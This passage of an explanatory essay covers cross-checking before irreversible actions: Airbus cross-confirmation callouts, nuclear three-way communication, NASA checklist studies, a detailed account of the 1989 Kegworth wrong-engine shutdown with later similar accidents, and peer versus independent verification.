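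The slides tell the answering pilot to check and then say "confirm", but they do not specify which engine instruments to read. This matters less in a fire, because the lit pushbutton identifies the engine. If an engine fails without a fire, the crew has to compare the two engines' speeds and fuel flows. During takeoff, the crew can also tell from the way the nose swings to one side and the pilot has to press a rudder pedal to keep straight. NASA notes that in cruise the sidestick and rudder pedals give no clue about which side has lost thrust. Both pilots should therefore read the engine display before either says "confirm". A pilot who only checks that his colleague's hand is on the lever he named will notice if he reached for the wrong lever, but not if he named the wrong engine.

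Two pilots can agree on the correct engine, follow the procedure perfectly and still shut down an engine that was not on fire. A leak of hot air from an engine can set off a false fire warning, and NASA lists no salient cue that would let the crew recognize it as false. Normal running does not prove the alarm false, because a burning engine may also run normally. With the other engine running, an unnecessary shutdown is usually much better than ignoring a real fire.

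### The list of controls and the exemption on the ground

The *Airbus A320 IAE Quick Reference Handbook* (2023), a version made for flight simulation, lists what the monitoring pilot may use only with the pilot flying's confirmation:

- engine master levers
- cockpit circuit breakers
- the inertial reference switches, which control the units that sense the aircraft's attitude and movement
- guarded switches in general.

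Airbus's advice to crews also includes the fire pushbutton and the switch that disconnects an engine's electrical generator, which pilots cannot reconnect in flight. The pilot flying controls the thrust levers, but the A330 and A340 slides require confirmation for them too.

Most of these controls are listed because a wrong movement is hard to reverse. Circuit breakers seem to be listed mainly because they are numerous and look alike. Before either pilot touches one, both must check that its label matches the affected system. The handbook also forbids either pilot from clearing a warning from the screen without the other's agreement. Clearing a warning does no damage in itself, but it can remove evidence the pilots need for the next confirmation.

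The requirement has a bracketed exemption, "except on ground". Airline pilots discussed the reason in *Airbus ECAM actions on ground*, a forum thread started by The Old Swedish (2014), where one of them quoted the same line from the handbook. When an engine catches fire on the ground, the captain sets the parking brake, then talks to the controllers, the cabin crew and the fire service to decide whether to evacuate. Meanwhile, the other pilot shuts down the engine alone. Stopping for confirmation at each lever would interrupt the captain's more urgent decision.

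This explanation comes from anonymous pilots rather than Airbus engineers, but it makes sense. Shutting down the wrong engine does little harm to a parked aircraft, whereas a late evacuation can kill people. In flight, shutting down the wrong engine is more dangerous than a delay, because the aircraft needs its remaining engine and the passengers cannot get out.

Not everyone in the thread liked the exemption. One pilot would confirm anyway because he saw no downside, and said a trainer had expected it of him in the simulator. Another would move the engine master switches without asking, since a crosscheck only delays the response to an emergency, but would still confirm circuit breakers, inertial reference switches and guarded switches, where he saw no reason to hurry. The handbook does not make this distinction. Airbus's rule is easier to remember during a fire, but his fits the reasoning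 better.

### Three-way communication in nuclear plants

A supervisor in a nuclear control room often cannot see the valve he wants closed, and the worker who will close it may be several floors away with a radio. Plants therefore use three-way communication. The sender gives an instruction, the receiver repeats it, and the sender says whether the repetition was right. The receiver does not start work until the sender has confirmed it.

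In a hypothetical example, a supervisor calls a field operator by name and says, "Close valve two Charlie Victor one-one-four." The operator repeats both the action and the full valve number, and the supervisor says, "That is correct." If the operator had answered "understood" or "closing it now", the supervisor would not have known whether the operator had heard the right number. Workers say "Charlie" and "Victor" instead of "C" and "V" because many letters sound alike over a radio.

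The third part distinguishes this from an ordinary read-back, because the operator in a plant has to wait for an answer. Air traffic controllers often let a correct read-back pass in silence, and a pilot cannot tell whether a silent controller agrees or was not listening.

Three-way communication confirms only that the operator heard the instruction correctly. If the supervisor reads from the wrong line of the procedure, the operator will repeat the wrong valve number and the supervisor will confirm it. The operator may also repeat the right number and then walk to the neighbouring valve, so plants add peer-checking, in which a colleague at the valve watches before the operator touches it.

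### How callouts decay

Degani and Wiener observed 42 crews from the spare cockpit seat on 72 flights at one American airline, and interviewed 15 pilots from seven airlines. Their study was qualitative, so it shows how callouts fail much better than it shows how often they fail.

Some crews recited the checklist from memory. At night, pilots took out the card but did not switch on a light to read it. Others touched the card without taking it from its slot, apparently out of habit. The pilot reading the list sometimes looked only at the card and left all the checking to his colleague. The colleague often gave the right answer as soon as he heard the question, without looking at the control. Some pilots called several items at once and got several answers back at once.

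A few pilots had noticed that they were not really checking, so they gave all the answers first and then looked around the cockpit to see whether the answers were true. This is better than not looking, but it works only if nothing interrupts them before they have looked.

The 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 at Dallas-Fort Worth shows how convincing a recited answer can sound. The crew tried to take off without extending the flaps, the panels that give a wing extra lift at low speed. On the cockpit recording, one crew member reads out "flaps" and another gives the correct response, "fifteen, fifteen, green light". Investigators found that the answer came less than a second after the question, which left little time to look at anything.

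Twenty years later, a second NASA study, *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), measured the problem. Berman, an airline pilot, watched 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and noted every departure from the written procedures that he could see, however small. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. The crews or others, such as air traffic controllers, caught 18 per cent.

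| Type of deviation | Seen | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist use | 194 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring, of which: | 391 | 22 (6%) |
| – late or omitted callouts | 211 | 12 (6%) |
| – omitted verifications | 113 | 1 (1%) |
| Operating the aircraft ("primary procedures") | 314 | 111 (35%) |
| All | 899 | 161 (18%) |

The other pilot caught about one in nine of all deviations, or 63 per cent of those that were caught. In 43 cases a pilot answered a checklist item without looking, answered before looking, or said a control was correctly set when it was not.

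A flight offers hundreds of opportunities for a deviation, and Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated on well under one per cent of them. On the 31 flights whose outcomes they analysed in detail, 89 per cent of the deviations had no visible effect. Other researchers have reported higher catch rates, 36 per cent on airline flights and 63 per cent in a simulator, perhaps partly because they did not record such trivial lapses. A single observer cannot tell whether a pilot missed an error or noticed it and thought it not worth mentioning.

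Even so, the differences between the rows of the table are informative. A light or gauge may reveal that someone has set up a system wrongly, and crews caught 32 of 62 such errors. Nobody notices a skipped check, because nothing happens. An omitted callout is particularly hard to catch because the only sign of it is that nobody speaks.

Reliable equipment also weakens callouts. Most of the late or omitted callouts were "one thousand feet to go", which a pilot should say just before an automatic chime sounds as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews missed this call about a third of the time, often because the pilot spoke only after hearing the chime, when the call added nothing. If somebody has set the altitude wrongly, the chime may not sound, and the pilot has lost the habit of speaking without it.

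Rank matters too. Captains who were monitoring caught 27.9 per cent of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1 per cent. The observations do not show whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or more often kept quiet about them. Simulator studies cited by Dismukes and Berman suggest that reluctance plays a part, since first officers tended to hint at an error where captains gave an order. Cross-confirmation should reduce this problem because it requires the first officer to answer, so they do not have to decide whether to interrupt.

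The two NASA studies give good reason to distrust routine callouts, but weaker reason to distrust rare ones such as those before an engine shutdown. Berman observed routine work on 60 flights, none of which involved a sudden emergency, so the 18 per cent catch rate should not be applied to wrong engine shutdowns. Crews seldom shut down an engine in flight, so they have less chance to turn the exchange into a habit, and they know that it matters. But they are also likely to be frightened and busy.

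### What a callout should contain

A callout has to identify a unique target, such as "engine one" rather than "the engine". At Kegworth, the captain gave the order to throttle back without naming an engine. On an Airbus overhead panel, which has rows of similar buttons, crews name the system, then the selector, then the action, as in "air, crossbleed, close". An AI agent's request for permission to delete "the old volume" also fails to identify a unique target.

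A callout should also state the evidence, so that the listener can dispute it. Dismukes and Berman recommend that a monitoring pilot say "20 knots fast", for example, when an approach is going wrong. Eleven of the 60 approaches were unstable at some point, with the speed, height or settings outside the airline's limits. None of the monitoring pilots said which value was wrong or by how much, and the airlines did not require them to. Eight of those crews landed even though the approach was still unstable at the height where the rules required them to abandon it. A flying pilot who hears a number knows what to correct, and a first officer may find a number easier to say than "this is unstable".

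Finally, a callout should include the expected result. Degani and Wiener quote a pilot whose heavily loaded aircraft needed flaps five on a hot day instead of the usual flaps one. Both pilots acknowledged this, then set flaps one out of habit and acknowledged "flaps one" on the checklist. That answer matched the actual setting, but neither pilot compared it with the setting they had agreed on, and the pilot noticed only halfway through the takeoff run. For an engine shutdown, the expected result might be that fuel flow on engine one falls to zero. If fuel flow on engine two falls instead, the crew learns of the error within seconds, when it has the best chance of reversing it.

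The monitoring pilot's full callout might be: "Fire light on engine one. Master one to off, fuel flow one to zero. Confirm?" This is much longer than "master one, confirm?" The obvious objection is that pilots will learn to recite it without looking, and the evidence for this is strong. Delta's crew recited a detailed answer in under a second. Pilots told Degani and Wiener that checklists turn into a "sing-song". At one airline, DC-9 crews had 81 items to check between engine start and takeoff, on an aircraft that made several short flights a day, and pilots there worried about poor discipline. Dismukes and Berman themselves warn that splitting a vague item into precise ones lengthens the list and makes it easier to miss something.

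Shortening the answer does not solve this, because short answers are even easier to recite. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, describe a pilot who hears "pressurization?", glances at one selector on a panel with six switches and two selectors, and says "set". In 2005 the crew of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left the pressurisation system in manual and missed the setting on two checklists. They passed out as the aircraft climbed, and all 121 people on board died.

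The length of an answer matters less than whether the pilot can know it without looking. "Set" is always the right answer, and "fifteen, fifteen, green light" probably was too on most of a crew's flights. A cabin pressure reading changes from one flight to the next, so the pilot has to read the gauge. Another pilot quoted by Degani and Wiener had answered "checked and set" before takeoff when a landing speed was still set. The pilot pointed out that saying the actual figure takes no longer.

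For the same reason, the second pilot should supply some of the evidence. If the monitoring pilot recites everything and asks "confirm?", the second pilot can agree just from hearing it. A second pilot who has to state the engine number and what its display shows can hardly answer without looking. Neither NASA study tested this wording, but it follows from the findings of both. Doing this for every switch would be tiresome, so airlines should keep it for the few controls on the confirmation list.

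Pointing also helps. At some airlines, one pilot points at a newly selected altitude while the other reads it aloud and points too. Berman saw a first officer point at each item on the overhead panel as he called it out, which drew both pilots' attention to the switch. Pointing at the right switch is hard without looking at it, and a colleague can see where a pilot points more easily than where he looks.

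None of this guarantees that the pilot will read the instrument correctly. NASA's eye-tracking studies, as described by the Flight Safety Foundation, found that pilots sometimes look at an instrument and see what they expect. Many of the pilots Degani and Wiener interviewed said this had happened to them. A pilot might look at a flap handle set to zero and call "flaps five" because it had always been at five at that point in the checklist. A pilot whose colleague says the right engine is failing has a similar expectation, because he usually hears the diagnosis before he looks at the display.

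## How two pilots at Kegworth shut down the working engine

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 crashed beside the M1 motorway near the English village of Kegworth, about 900 metres short of the runway at East Midlands Airport. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died. A fan blade in the left engine had broken nearly 20 minutes earlier, and the pilots had shut down the undamaged right engine. They had discussed which engine was failing, agreed, and shut down the one they intended to. Both pilots survived, and investigators recovered good recordings of the cockpit and the engines, so we know in unusual detail how two people came to agree on the wrong engine.

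### The first two minutes

*Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire* (Trimble, 1990), the official account from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), shows that both pilots had little experience on the 737-400. The captain had more than 13,000 hours of experience, but only 23 on this version of the 737. The first officer had 53 hours on it and had been flying jet airliners for six months. The aircraft was also nearly new, with 521 hours flown.

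The first officer was flying from London towards Belfast. As the aircraft climbed through 28,300 feet, the outer part of one of the left engine's 38 fan blades snapped off. The engine began to surge, which means that the airflow through its compressor repeatedly broke down. Each breakdown made a thud and shook the aircraft. The unbalanced fan also rubbed against the seals around it, producing a burning smell that the air conditioning carried into the cockpit. No warning light or bell went off.

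| Time after onset | Crew | Engines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pilots notice shaking and a smell of fire | Left surges, right runs steadily |
| 8 seconds | Captain disconnects the autopilot and takes control | Left still surging |
| Before 19 seconds | Captain asks which engine it is. First officer: "It's the le... it's the right one" | Left still surging |
| About 19 seconds | Captain: "Okay, throttle it back." The crew disconnect the autothrottle and the first officer closes the right throttle | Left stops surging within about two seconds but still vibrates |
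| 43 seconds | Captain orders the shutdown, then decides to wait | Right idles normally |
| 2 minutes 7 seconds | First officer cuts the fuel to the right engine | Right stops |
| 7 minutes 23 seconds | Captain starts to review the symptoms, and a radio call interrupts him | Left runs at low power |
| 15 minutes | Captain adds power to level off | Left vibration returns to the top of the gauge |
| 18 minutes 44 seconds | Captain calls for a restart of the right engine | Left loses power |
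| 19 minutes 38 seconds | The aircraft hits the ground | |

Nobody knows why the first officer began to say "left" and then said "right". He could not later remember what he had seen on the instruments. Trimble suggests that the first officer may have found them hard to read, or may have looked only during a lull. When investigators replayed the recorded data on a simulator's display, the left engine's readings settled for six seconds, starting about nine seconds after the surging began, before it resumed. The captain took over the flying at about the time the readings settled, which freed the first officer to study the instruments, so it is plausible that he looked while they were steady.

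Another clue was the aircraft's slow roll to the left, through 16 degrees, in the 11 seconds between the captain disconnecting the autopilot and the first officer closing the right throttle. The captain did not correct the roll, and Trimble takes this as a sign that the captain had not noticed the left engine losing thrust.

The pilots acted quickly at first, but they then had time to reconsider, because 84 seconds passed between the captain's order to shut down the engine and the moment the pilots cut its fuel. After giving the order, the captain remarked that the engine seemed to be running all right and that they should wait and see. He and the first officer spoke to air traffic control and to their company, and the first officer observed that they still had smoke. The cockpit recording contains no sign that either pilot compared the two engines during this time.

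### Why the shaking stopped

The shuddering and thudding stopped almost as soon as the pilots closed the right throttle. Trimble thinks only an exceptional crew would have doubted that closing the throttle had stopped them. He attributes the coincidence to the autothrottle, the system that moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen engine speed.

With part of a blade missing, the left engine could no longer sustain full climb power. When its fan speed fell below the target, the autothrottle moved the left throttle forward, which is the wrong response to a surge. But the autothrottle was also designed to avoid overdriving an unresponsive engine, so it temporarily aimed for a lower speed if the fan speed fell more than 10 per cent below the target. The left throttle therefore moved back and forth as the engine surged and recovered.

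The crew disconnected the autothrottle so that they could close the right throttle by hand. The autothrottle happened to have just reduced the left engine's power, and the left throttle stayed at that slightly lower setting, where the damaged engine could run without surging. Trimble considers this the most probable explanation for why the shuddering stopped. If it is correct, the pilots stopped the shuddering by disconnecting the autothrottle, not by closing the right throttle.

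A crew deciding between the engines can treat the result of closing the right throttle as evidence. The odds should change according to

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{stops})}{P(\text{left} \mid \text{stops})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{left})} \times \frac{P(\text{stops} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{stops} \mid \text{left})},$$

where "right" and "left" stand for the engine at fault, and "stops" means that the shuddering stops. The pilots had good reason to think the last fraction was large, since closing a healthy engine's throttle should not cure the other engine. But they had changed two things at once. With the autothrottle disconnected at that moment, the shuddering would have stopped whichever engine was at fault, so the fraction was close to one and they had learned almost nothing.

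Trimble says closing the right throttle would have been entirely appropriate if the captain had lacked any clear indication from the instruments and had reduced power on each engine in turn to find the one causing the vibration. British Midland's checklist for smoke in the air conditioning also tested each side in turn. The crew switched off the air supply on the right side, and if the smoke continued, they switched it back on before trying the left.

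The same idea would have helped the pilots check the engines, even though the shuddering had stopped. If they had pushed the right throttle forward again, the right engine would have returned to climb power without shaking the aircraft, and its vibration gauge would have stayed low. This would have taken seconds, and at nearly 30,000 feet they had plenty of time.

### How a reversible step removed the evidence

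Before the first officer closed the throttle, the two engines were running under the same conditions, so the pilots could judge each engine by comparing it with the other. The left engine's fan speed swung between 99 and 74 per cent while the right engine's stayed constant. The FAA's *British Midland Flight 92, G-OBME*, a page in the US agency's collection of accident lessons, reports that the left engine's exhaust was about 100°C hotter than the right's, peaking at a difference of about 125°C.

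After the first officer closed the right engine's throttle, the two engines' readings differed because the right was idling and the left was at climb power. The crew could no longer compare the readings to tell that the right engine was healthy and the left engine's exhaust was slightly hot.

| Reading | Before the right throttle closed | With the right engine idling | During the descent |
|---|---|---|---|
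| Fan speed | Left swings widely, right steady | Left steady, right low because it is idling | Left normal for low power, right stopped |
| Exhaust temperature | Left rises from 780°C to as much as 900°C | Left about 50°C above its earlier value, right not comparable | Left still high for its speed, but not obviously |
| Fuel flow | Left low and fluctuating | Left still erratic | Left higher than normal |
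| Vibration | Left at maximum, right normal | Left at maximum, right normal | Left falls to about 2 units out of 5, right zero |

Kegworth shows a drawback of closing the throttle first, as Airbus's otherwise sensible procedure does. Pilots can reopen a throttle, but while it is closed they lack the evidence they would need to realize they should. They should therefore compare the engines before closing a throttle, or restore power and compare them before cutting off the fuel.

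The same problem can occur when managing storage. Suppose an engineer disconnects a storage volume to see whether anyone complains, and later checks its activity before deleting it. The volume will show no activity because it is disconnected, but this looks like proof that nobody was using it. The disconnection was reversible, but it destroyed the most useful evidence for deciding whether to go ahead with the irreversible deletion.

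Cutting the fuel to the right engine at Kegworth was reversible for most of the descent, because the engine was undamaged and the crew could have restarted it. The FAA calculates that when the captain added power at 3,000 feet, almost five minutes before the crash, the aircraft was still flying fast enough for the crew to restart the engine with its starter, which can take up to three minutes. Because the crew were slow to notice their error, they had only 54 seconds left to correct it when the left engine failed at 900 feet.

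The FAA says the first officer then tried to restart the right engine using only the air flowing through it, which could not have worked at that speed. Trimble found no evidence of whether he also tried the starter, which needed compressed air that the failing left engine probably could not supply. The handbook's drill for restarting an engine after both had failed covered only the left one, so the first officer would have had to improvise a procedure for the right. Trimble doubts that even an improvised procedure would have produced power in time.

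### The fuel lever and the second pilot

A guard on the fuel lever could not have helped, because the first officer moved the lever he meant to move.

The second pilot should have been a better defence. Before either pilot touched a throttle, the captain asked which engine was failing and the first officer answered, but the captain accepted this diagnosis without checking it. He said later that he had looked at the instruments and found no clear indication, and Trimble thinks he probably assumed that the first officer had found one. The two pilots therefore agreed on a diagnosis that at most one of them had based on the instruments.

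The captain also gave his own reason for suspecting the right engine: he believed that the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin, and that the right engine supplied most of the cabin's air. This would have been a fair inference on some aircraft he had flown before. But on the 737-400 the left engine also supplied some of the cabin's air, and the FAA notes that it fed air directly to the cockpit, so smoke in the cockpit was a reason to suspect the left engine. Trimble doubts that the captain's reasoning had much influence in the few seconds before he acted. If it did, he may have taken two errors that happened to agree as confirmation.

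Airbus-style cross-confirmation would have prevented the error only if the captain had checked the right-hand engine's fan speed and vibration, which were normal, and not just the position of the first officer's hand. He would also have had to take some of his attention off flying the aircraft, and he had made that harder by disconnecting the autopilot.

Rank does not seem to explain the failure. The captain had been a captain for 14 years and the first officer was new to jets, but on the recording the crew sound relaxed, use first names and show no undue deference. The change of roles may have mattered more. The first officer had been flying when the blade broke, so he had probably been paying less attention to the engine instruments than a monitoring pilot would have, and after the switch he suddenly had to interpret them.

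### The checklist

Boeing trained pilots not to act until they had positively identified a problem. British Midland said its instructors taught the same. But its checklists had separate drills for high vibration and smoke, and none for the two together.

The vibration drill could still have prevented the accident. It had been in the pilots' handbook since May 1988 and applied when an engine's vibration gauge read above 4 units and the crew could feel the aircraft vibrating. The crew then had to reduce that engine's power until the reading fell below 4, but did not need to shut the engine down. To use the drill, the pilots would have had to look at the gauge. Boeing had introduced the drill in a bulletin after the captain completed his 737 training, but British Midland had issued a copy to all its 737 pilots.

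The first officer instead chose the checklist for engine failure and shutdown. Radio calls interrupted him, and he resumed it about two minutes after the vibration began. By then the pilots had already chosen the wrong engine, so following the checklist accurately meant shutting down the working one. Trimble says they should have used the checklist for fire and severe damage if they really believed the engine was on fire, as the first officer had told air traffic control.

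Their simulator training may also have encouraged a shutdown, because almost every engine problem that British Midland's pilots practised ended with one. In the real emergency, the pilots wanted something definite to do, and they did what they had rehearsed. Leaving both engines running while they investigated would have been much safer, because the damaged engine posed no immediate threat to the aircraft's structure or control.

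### The vibration gauge

The vibration readings pointed to the damaged left engine throughout. In tests after the accident, the gauge reached its maximum of 5 units within about two seconds of a simulated blade failure. During the flight, the left engine's reading stayed at that maximum for about three minutes, but neither pilot remembered seeing it. The duration is approximate because the flight recorder sampled vibration only once every 64 seconds.

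The captain rarely included the vibration gauges in his scan because his time on older aircraft had led him to think them unreliable. That was largely true of early vibration monitors, which often reacted to things other than the engines, such as a rough runway, and some airlines had permission to disconnect or remove them. The 737-400's monitor ignored vibrations that did not match the speed of an engine's rotating parts, and was much more reliable. Nobody had pointed out the improvement to the captain. The first officer had no earlier jet experience to make him distrust the gauges, but his training had not taught him to use them to diagnose a failure.

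The vibration gauge was also easy to miss. The 737-400 had replaced mechanical needles with small lit segments around the edge of each dial. At its maximum, the left vibration pointer was close to the left engine's oil quantity, shown in larger digits of the same colour. No light or sound drew attention to a high reading. British Midland had no simulator with the new display, so the pilots had learned about it on a one-day course. A pilot was therefore likely to see abnormal readings on it for the first time in a real aircraft with a failing engine.

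After the accident, the AAIB surveyed 120 pilots, more than nine-tenths of those in the UK who had used the engine display. Most thought it showed readings clearly, but 64 per cent of British Midland's pilots and 39 per cent of those at other airlines thought it was ineffective at drawing attention to rapid changes. The British Midland pilots may have judged it more harshly because of the crash, and many pilots were still getting used to it. Even so, 39 per cent is high for an instrument whose readings matter most when they change.

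Trimble blames the wrong diagnosis on the pilots' haste, not on the display, which had shown the correct readings. He also says that they would probably not have made the error if the gauges had included a visual warning. These conclusions are compatible, but the second is more useful to a designer. Telling pilots to stay calm in an unfamiliar emergency had plainly not been enough, and other aircraft of the time, including the Boeing 757, already alerted their crews to high vibration.

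### What the cabin crew saw

Three cabin crew members at the back of the aircraft saw fire coming from the left engine, as did many passengers. According to Trimble, the accident could have been prevented if one of the crew members had told the pilots.

Soon after the shutdown, the captain called the senior cabin crew member forward and asked whether there had been smoke in the cabin. The crew member said yes. The question was too narrow, because smoke in the cabin fitted the captain's theory about the right engine and the answer didn't show where the fire was. If the captain had asked what people had seen, and on which side, the crew member might have gone to find out. About a minute later, the crew member returned and said the passengers were very panicky, but again didn't mention flames.

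The captain then told the passengers that the right engine had caused the smoke and that he had shut it down. More than a hundred people now had a chance to correct him. Some who had seen the fire on the left were puzzled, but none mentioned this to the cabin crew. They may have thought he had misspoken or knew of another problem on the right. The three crew members who had seen the flames later said they had not heard him name an engine, perhaps because they were busy with their duties.

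Cabin crew also had reasons not to interrupt. They knew that pilots need to concentrate in an emergency, and they assumed the instruments would show the pilots any fire. Their training did not cover when to interrupt anyway. Passengers are even less likely to correct a captain, so it would be unreasonable to count them as a safeguard.

More than seven minutes after the vibration began, the captain started to go over the symptoms with the first officer. This was the last chance for a review, but air traffic control interrupted with a new heading, a descent and a change of frequency, and he did not resume. The first officer also spent two minutes trying unsuccessfully to set up the navigation display for the new airport. By this time the left engine was at low power and its vibration had dropped, so even a proper review might have missed the problem.

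### What the AAIB recommended

The AAIB made 31 recommendations, most of them to the UK's Civil Aviation Authority. Many dealt with the engine itself or with the seats, floors and luggage bins that had failed in the crash. Trimble's *Safety recommendations* (1990) also include measures for nearly every weakness in the crew's defences:

| Weakness | Recommended response |
|---|---|
| Pilots disregarded the vibration gauges | Teach pilots their value, and add a signal that draws attention to a maximum reading |
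| The new display was unfamiliar and hard to read at a glance | Test new displays on ordinary airline pilots, with abnormal readings, and give crews simulator practice before they fly with them |
| No drill covered vibration with smoke | Ask Boeing to add one to the flight manuals |
| Pilots acted before they had weighed the evidence | Review technical training, and evaluate simulator exercises in decision-making |
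| Nobody in the cabin reported the flames | Train pilots and cabin crew together, and speed up research on cameras that show the outside of the aircraft |
| Radio calls and reprogramming took up the pilots' time | Review whether controllers should offer a separate frequency, and practise reprogramming for an unplanned airport |

In February 1989, about six weeks after the crash and before its final report, the AAIB issued its recommendations on smoke, the pilots' attitude to vibration gauges and the flight manuals.

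The AAIB made 31 recommendations, none of them for a new guard on the fuel lever or new wording for confirming a shutdown. It concentrated on giving pilots better evidence and teaching them to use it. This seems right, since the crew had enough opportunities to agree. But a requirement for both pilots to state the vibration readings before closing a throttle would have been easy to add.

### The same failure on a Dan-Air flight

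Five months later, on 9 June 1989, the same kind of blade broke in the left engine of another Boeing 737-400, belonging to the airline Dan-Air. It was also climbing at high power, through about 25,000 feet, and had the same type of engine display. The crew felt severe vibration and saw smoke in the cockpit almost immediately. They shut down the correct engine and landed safely.

They identified the left engine as the faulty one from the vibration gauge alone. The captain glanced repeatedly at the other engine instruments and thought the readings for the two engines matched. The first officer saw nothing unusual apart from the high vibration on the left, though he could not remember checking the left engine's other instruments after identifying it. He said the shaking made the small displays hard to read.

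The recorder shows that the left engine's fuel flow began to fall within two seconds and reached zero within nine, but the crew missed it. Investigators could not explain why the captain saw no sign of this, since the display had no known fault that could have hidden it. This makes the Kegworth pilots' failure to read their instruments look less unusual and strengthens the case for a conspicuous vibration warning.

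The Dan-Air crew didn't take much longer than the Kegworth crew, and they chose the correct engine. The captain said that it took him time to be certain, but the recorder shows that the left throttle was fully closed 24 seconds after the vibration began. At Kegworth, the captain ordered the throttle back after about 19 seconds, and a few more seconds spent on the correct instrument would have been enough to identify the failing engine.

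The two flights differ in ways that limit the comparison. The Dan-Air engine lost power completely and kept vibrating strongly even after the crew shut it down, so they did not get the same false reassurance as the Kegworth crew. They were also flying after Kegworth, when the AAIB had already published a bulletin on the crash and British 737 pilots had an obvious reason to look at their vibration gauges. This second difference is encouraging because it suggests that crews could learn to use the gauge without any change to the aircraft.

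Two days after the Dan-Air failure, a blade broke in the right engine of another British Midland 737-400. Its crew saw high vibration and a low, fluctuating fan speed on that side. They reduced the engine to idle, the vibration eased, and they landed without shutting it down. This crew had the advantage of a clear fan-speed reading and no smoke in the cockpit. But idling the engine was also safer in principle than shutting it down, because they could have restored its power at any time if they had chosen the wrong one.

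### Later shutdowns of the wrong engine

Kegworth is one of a group of accidents in which the aircraft could have survived an engine problem but the response to it was fatal. According to the FAA, a 1993 report by the Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade body, put the number at about three a year worldwide. Shutdowns of the wrong engine account for only some of these, because the figure covers every kind of inappropriate response to an engine malfunction.

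In December 1994 a Jetstream 3100 commuter aircraft crashed near Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina, after its captain wrongly concluded from a brief indication that an engine had failed. The FAA then asked for a wider study. In 1998 the Aerospace Industries Association and its European counterpart published it as *Propulsion System Malfunction Plus Inappropriate Crew Response*. They blamed a lack of training in recognising engine malfunctions, and simulators that represented them misleadingly. A pilot who practises on an inaccurate simulator may become more confident without becoming better at diagnosis. In 2009 the FAA and an airline association produced training material and simulator data to address the problem.

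Better displays and training did not prevent the crash of TransAsia Airways Flight 235 in Taipei on 4 February 2015. Shortly after takeoff, a faulty automatic system on the ATR 72 turboprop feathered the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so it produced almost no thrust. A cockpit warning identified the right engine. The captain, who was flying, said he would pull back the left engine's throttle. The first officer asked him to wait and cross-check, but the captain reduced the left engine's power and later shut it down. Just before the aircraft hit a river, he realised he had pulled back the wrong throttle. Of the 58 people on board, 43 died.

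Taiwan's investigators found that the crew had not followed the procedure for identifying the failed engine. Cross-confirmation failed differently here than at Kegworth. The TransAsia first officer asked for the check and had a clear warning to check against, but nothing kept the lever in place while he did so. A spoken rule works only if the person with a hand on the control waits for the answer. The crew also had little time to recover, because the aircraft crashed about two minutes after the first warning.

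The case of Jeju Air Flight 2216 is less clear. On 29 December 2024 the Boeing 737-800 struck birds while approaching Muan in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, ran off the runway and hit an embankment, and 179 of the 181 people on board died. South Korean investigators said in their preliminary report of January 2025 that they had found bird remains in both engines and that both flight recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash.

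In July 2025 the investigators told bereaved families that the crew had shut down the left engine although the right was more badly damaged, according to news reports. Relatives and pilots objected to releasing this conclusion without the supporting data, and the investigators cancelled its planned publication. They had not published a final report by the end of 2025. The crew may therefore have shut down the wrong engine, but the findings published by then do not establish how much power either engine could still produce, or whether the pilots had confused the two.

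## Checking by a second person and how far it is independent

At Kegworth, the captain accepted the first officer's diagnosis without checking it, so his agreement was little evidence that it was right. Risk analysts use the term "dependence" when a checker is more likely to fail if the person he checks has failed. Nuclear plants try to reduce dependence with rules about when the checker looks, where he stands and what he knows about the other person's work. These rules work best for actions that somebody can still correct afterwards, but irreversible actions most need a second person.

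### Three kinds of check

The U.S. Department of Energy's 2009 handbook on human performance, which the department still lists as current, describes three ways for one worker to check another: peer-checking, concurrent verification and independent verification. Suppose an operator has to open breaker 14 in a row of twenty identical breakers.

In peer-checking, a colleague helps the operator avoid an error during the job. If the job is to operate a breaker, for example, the operator finds it and compares its label with the procedure. The colleague does the same, and they agree on the breaker and what to do with it. The colleague then watches the operator's hand, stops him if he reaches for the wrong breaker, and otherwise tells him that the action was correct. Peer-checking is fairly informal, and an operator can ask for it whenever he feels unsure.

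Concurrent verification is more formal. The procedure lists the steps that need it, and the second person must be qualified to verify them. The two people go to the breaker together, but each separately confirms that it is number 14 and that it is closed. They agree on the action, the verifier watches the operator open the breaker, and each then confirms that it is open. Both sign for the step. The handbook recommends this method where an error would cause immediate and possibly irreversible harm.

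In independent verification, the operator opens breaker 14, checks it, signs and leaves. The verifier comes later and alone, finds the breaker from its label, notes its position and compares that with the procedure. He must not move the breaker, even if it is in the wrong position, because that would be a new action that nobody had checked. He should report the discrepancy to a supervisor instead.

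| | Peer-checking | Concurrent verification | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the second person looks | Before and during the action | Before, during and after the action | After the action |
| Whether he sees the first person act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether he can stop a wrong action | Yes | Yes | No |

### Why the better check comes too late

According to the handbook, independent verification is more likely to catch an error than either side-by-side check, because the performer has not influenced the verifier. The Department of Energy's *Guide to Good Practices for Independent Verification* (1993) explains that a verifier who sees an operator read the procedure, check a label, operate the component and tick off the step will naturally assume that the operator did it correctly. The operator may have misread the procedure or the label, but the verifier has little reason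 to reread them after watching a confident performance.

The guide therefore recommends separating the two people by time and distance. A verifier who arrives later, without having seen which breaker the operator chose, has to find the right one himself. If the operator opened breaker 15 instead of breaker 14, the verifier will go to breaker 14 and find it still closed.

The drawback is that nobody may notice an error until the verifier arrives. For a valve on a standby pump, an hour's delay is usually harmless, because a wrong position matters only when somebody needs the pump. But if an operator cuts off fuel to an engine or deletes the only copy of a database, even an excellent verifier who arrives an hour later is too late to prevent the damage.

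Some reversible actions have a similar problem. If a throttle valve is set partly open, a verifier who arrives later may not be able to tell how far it is open without moving it, so he has to watch the operator set it. A jumper, a temporary wire that connects two points in a circuit, can shut down important equipment as soon as a technician attaches it to the wrong terminal, so a second person has to check the intended connection before the technician makes it.

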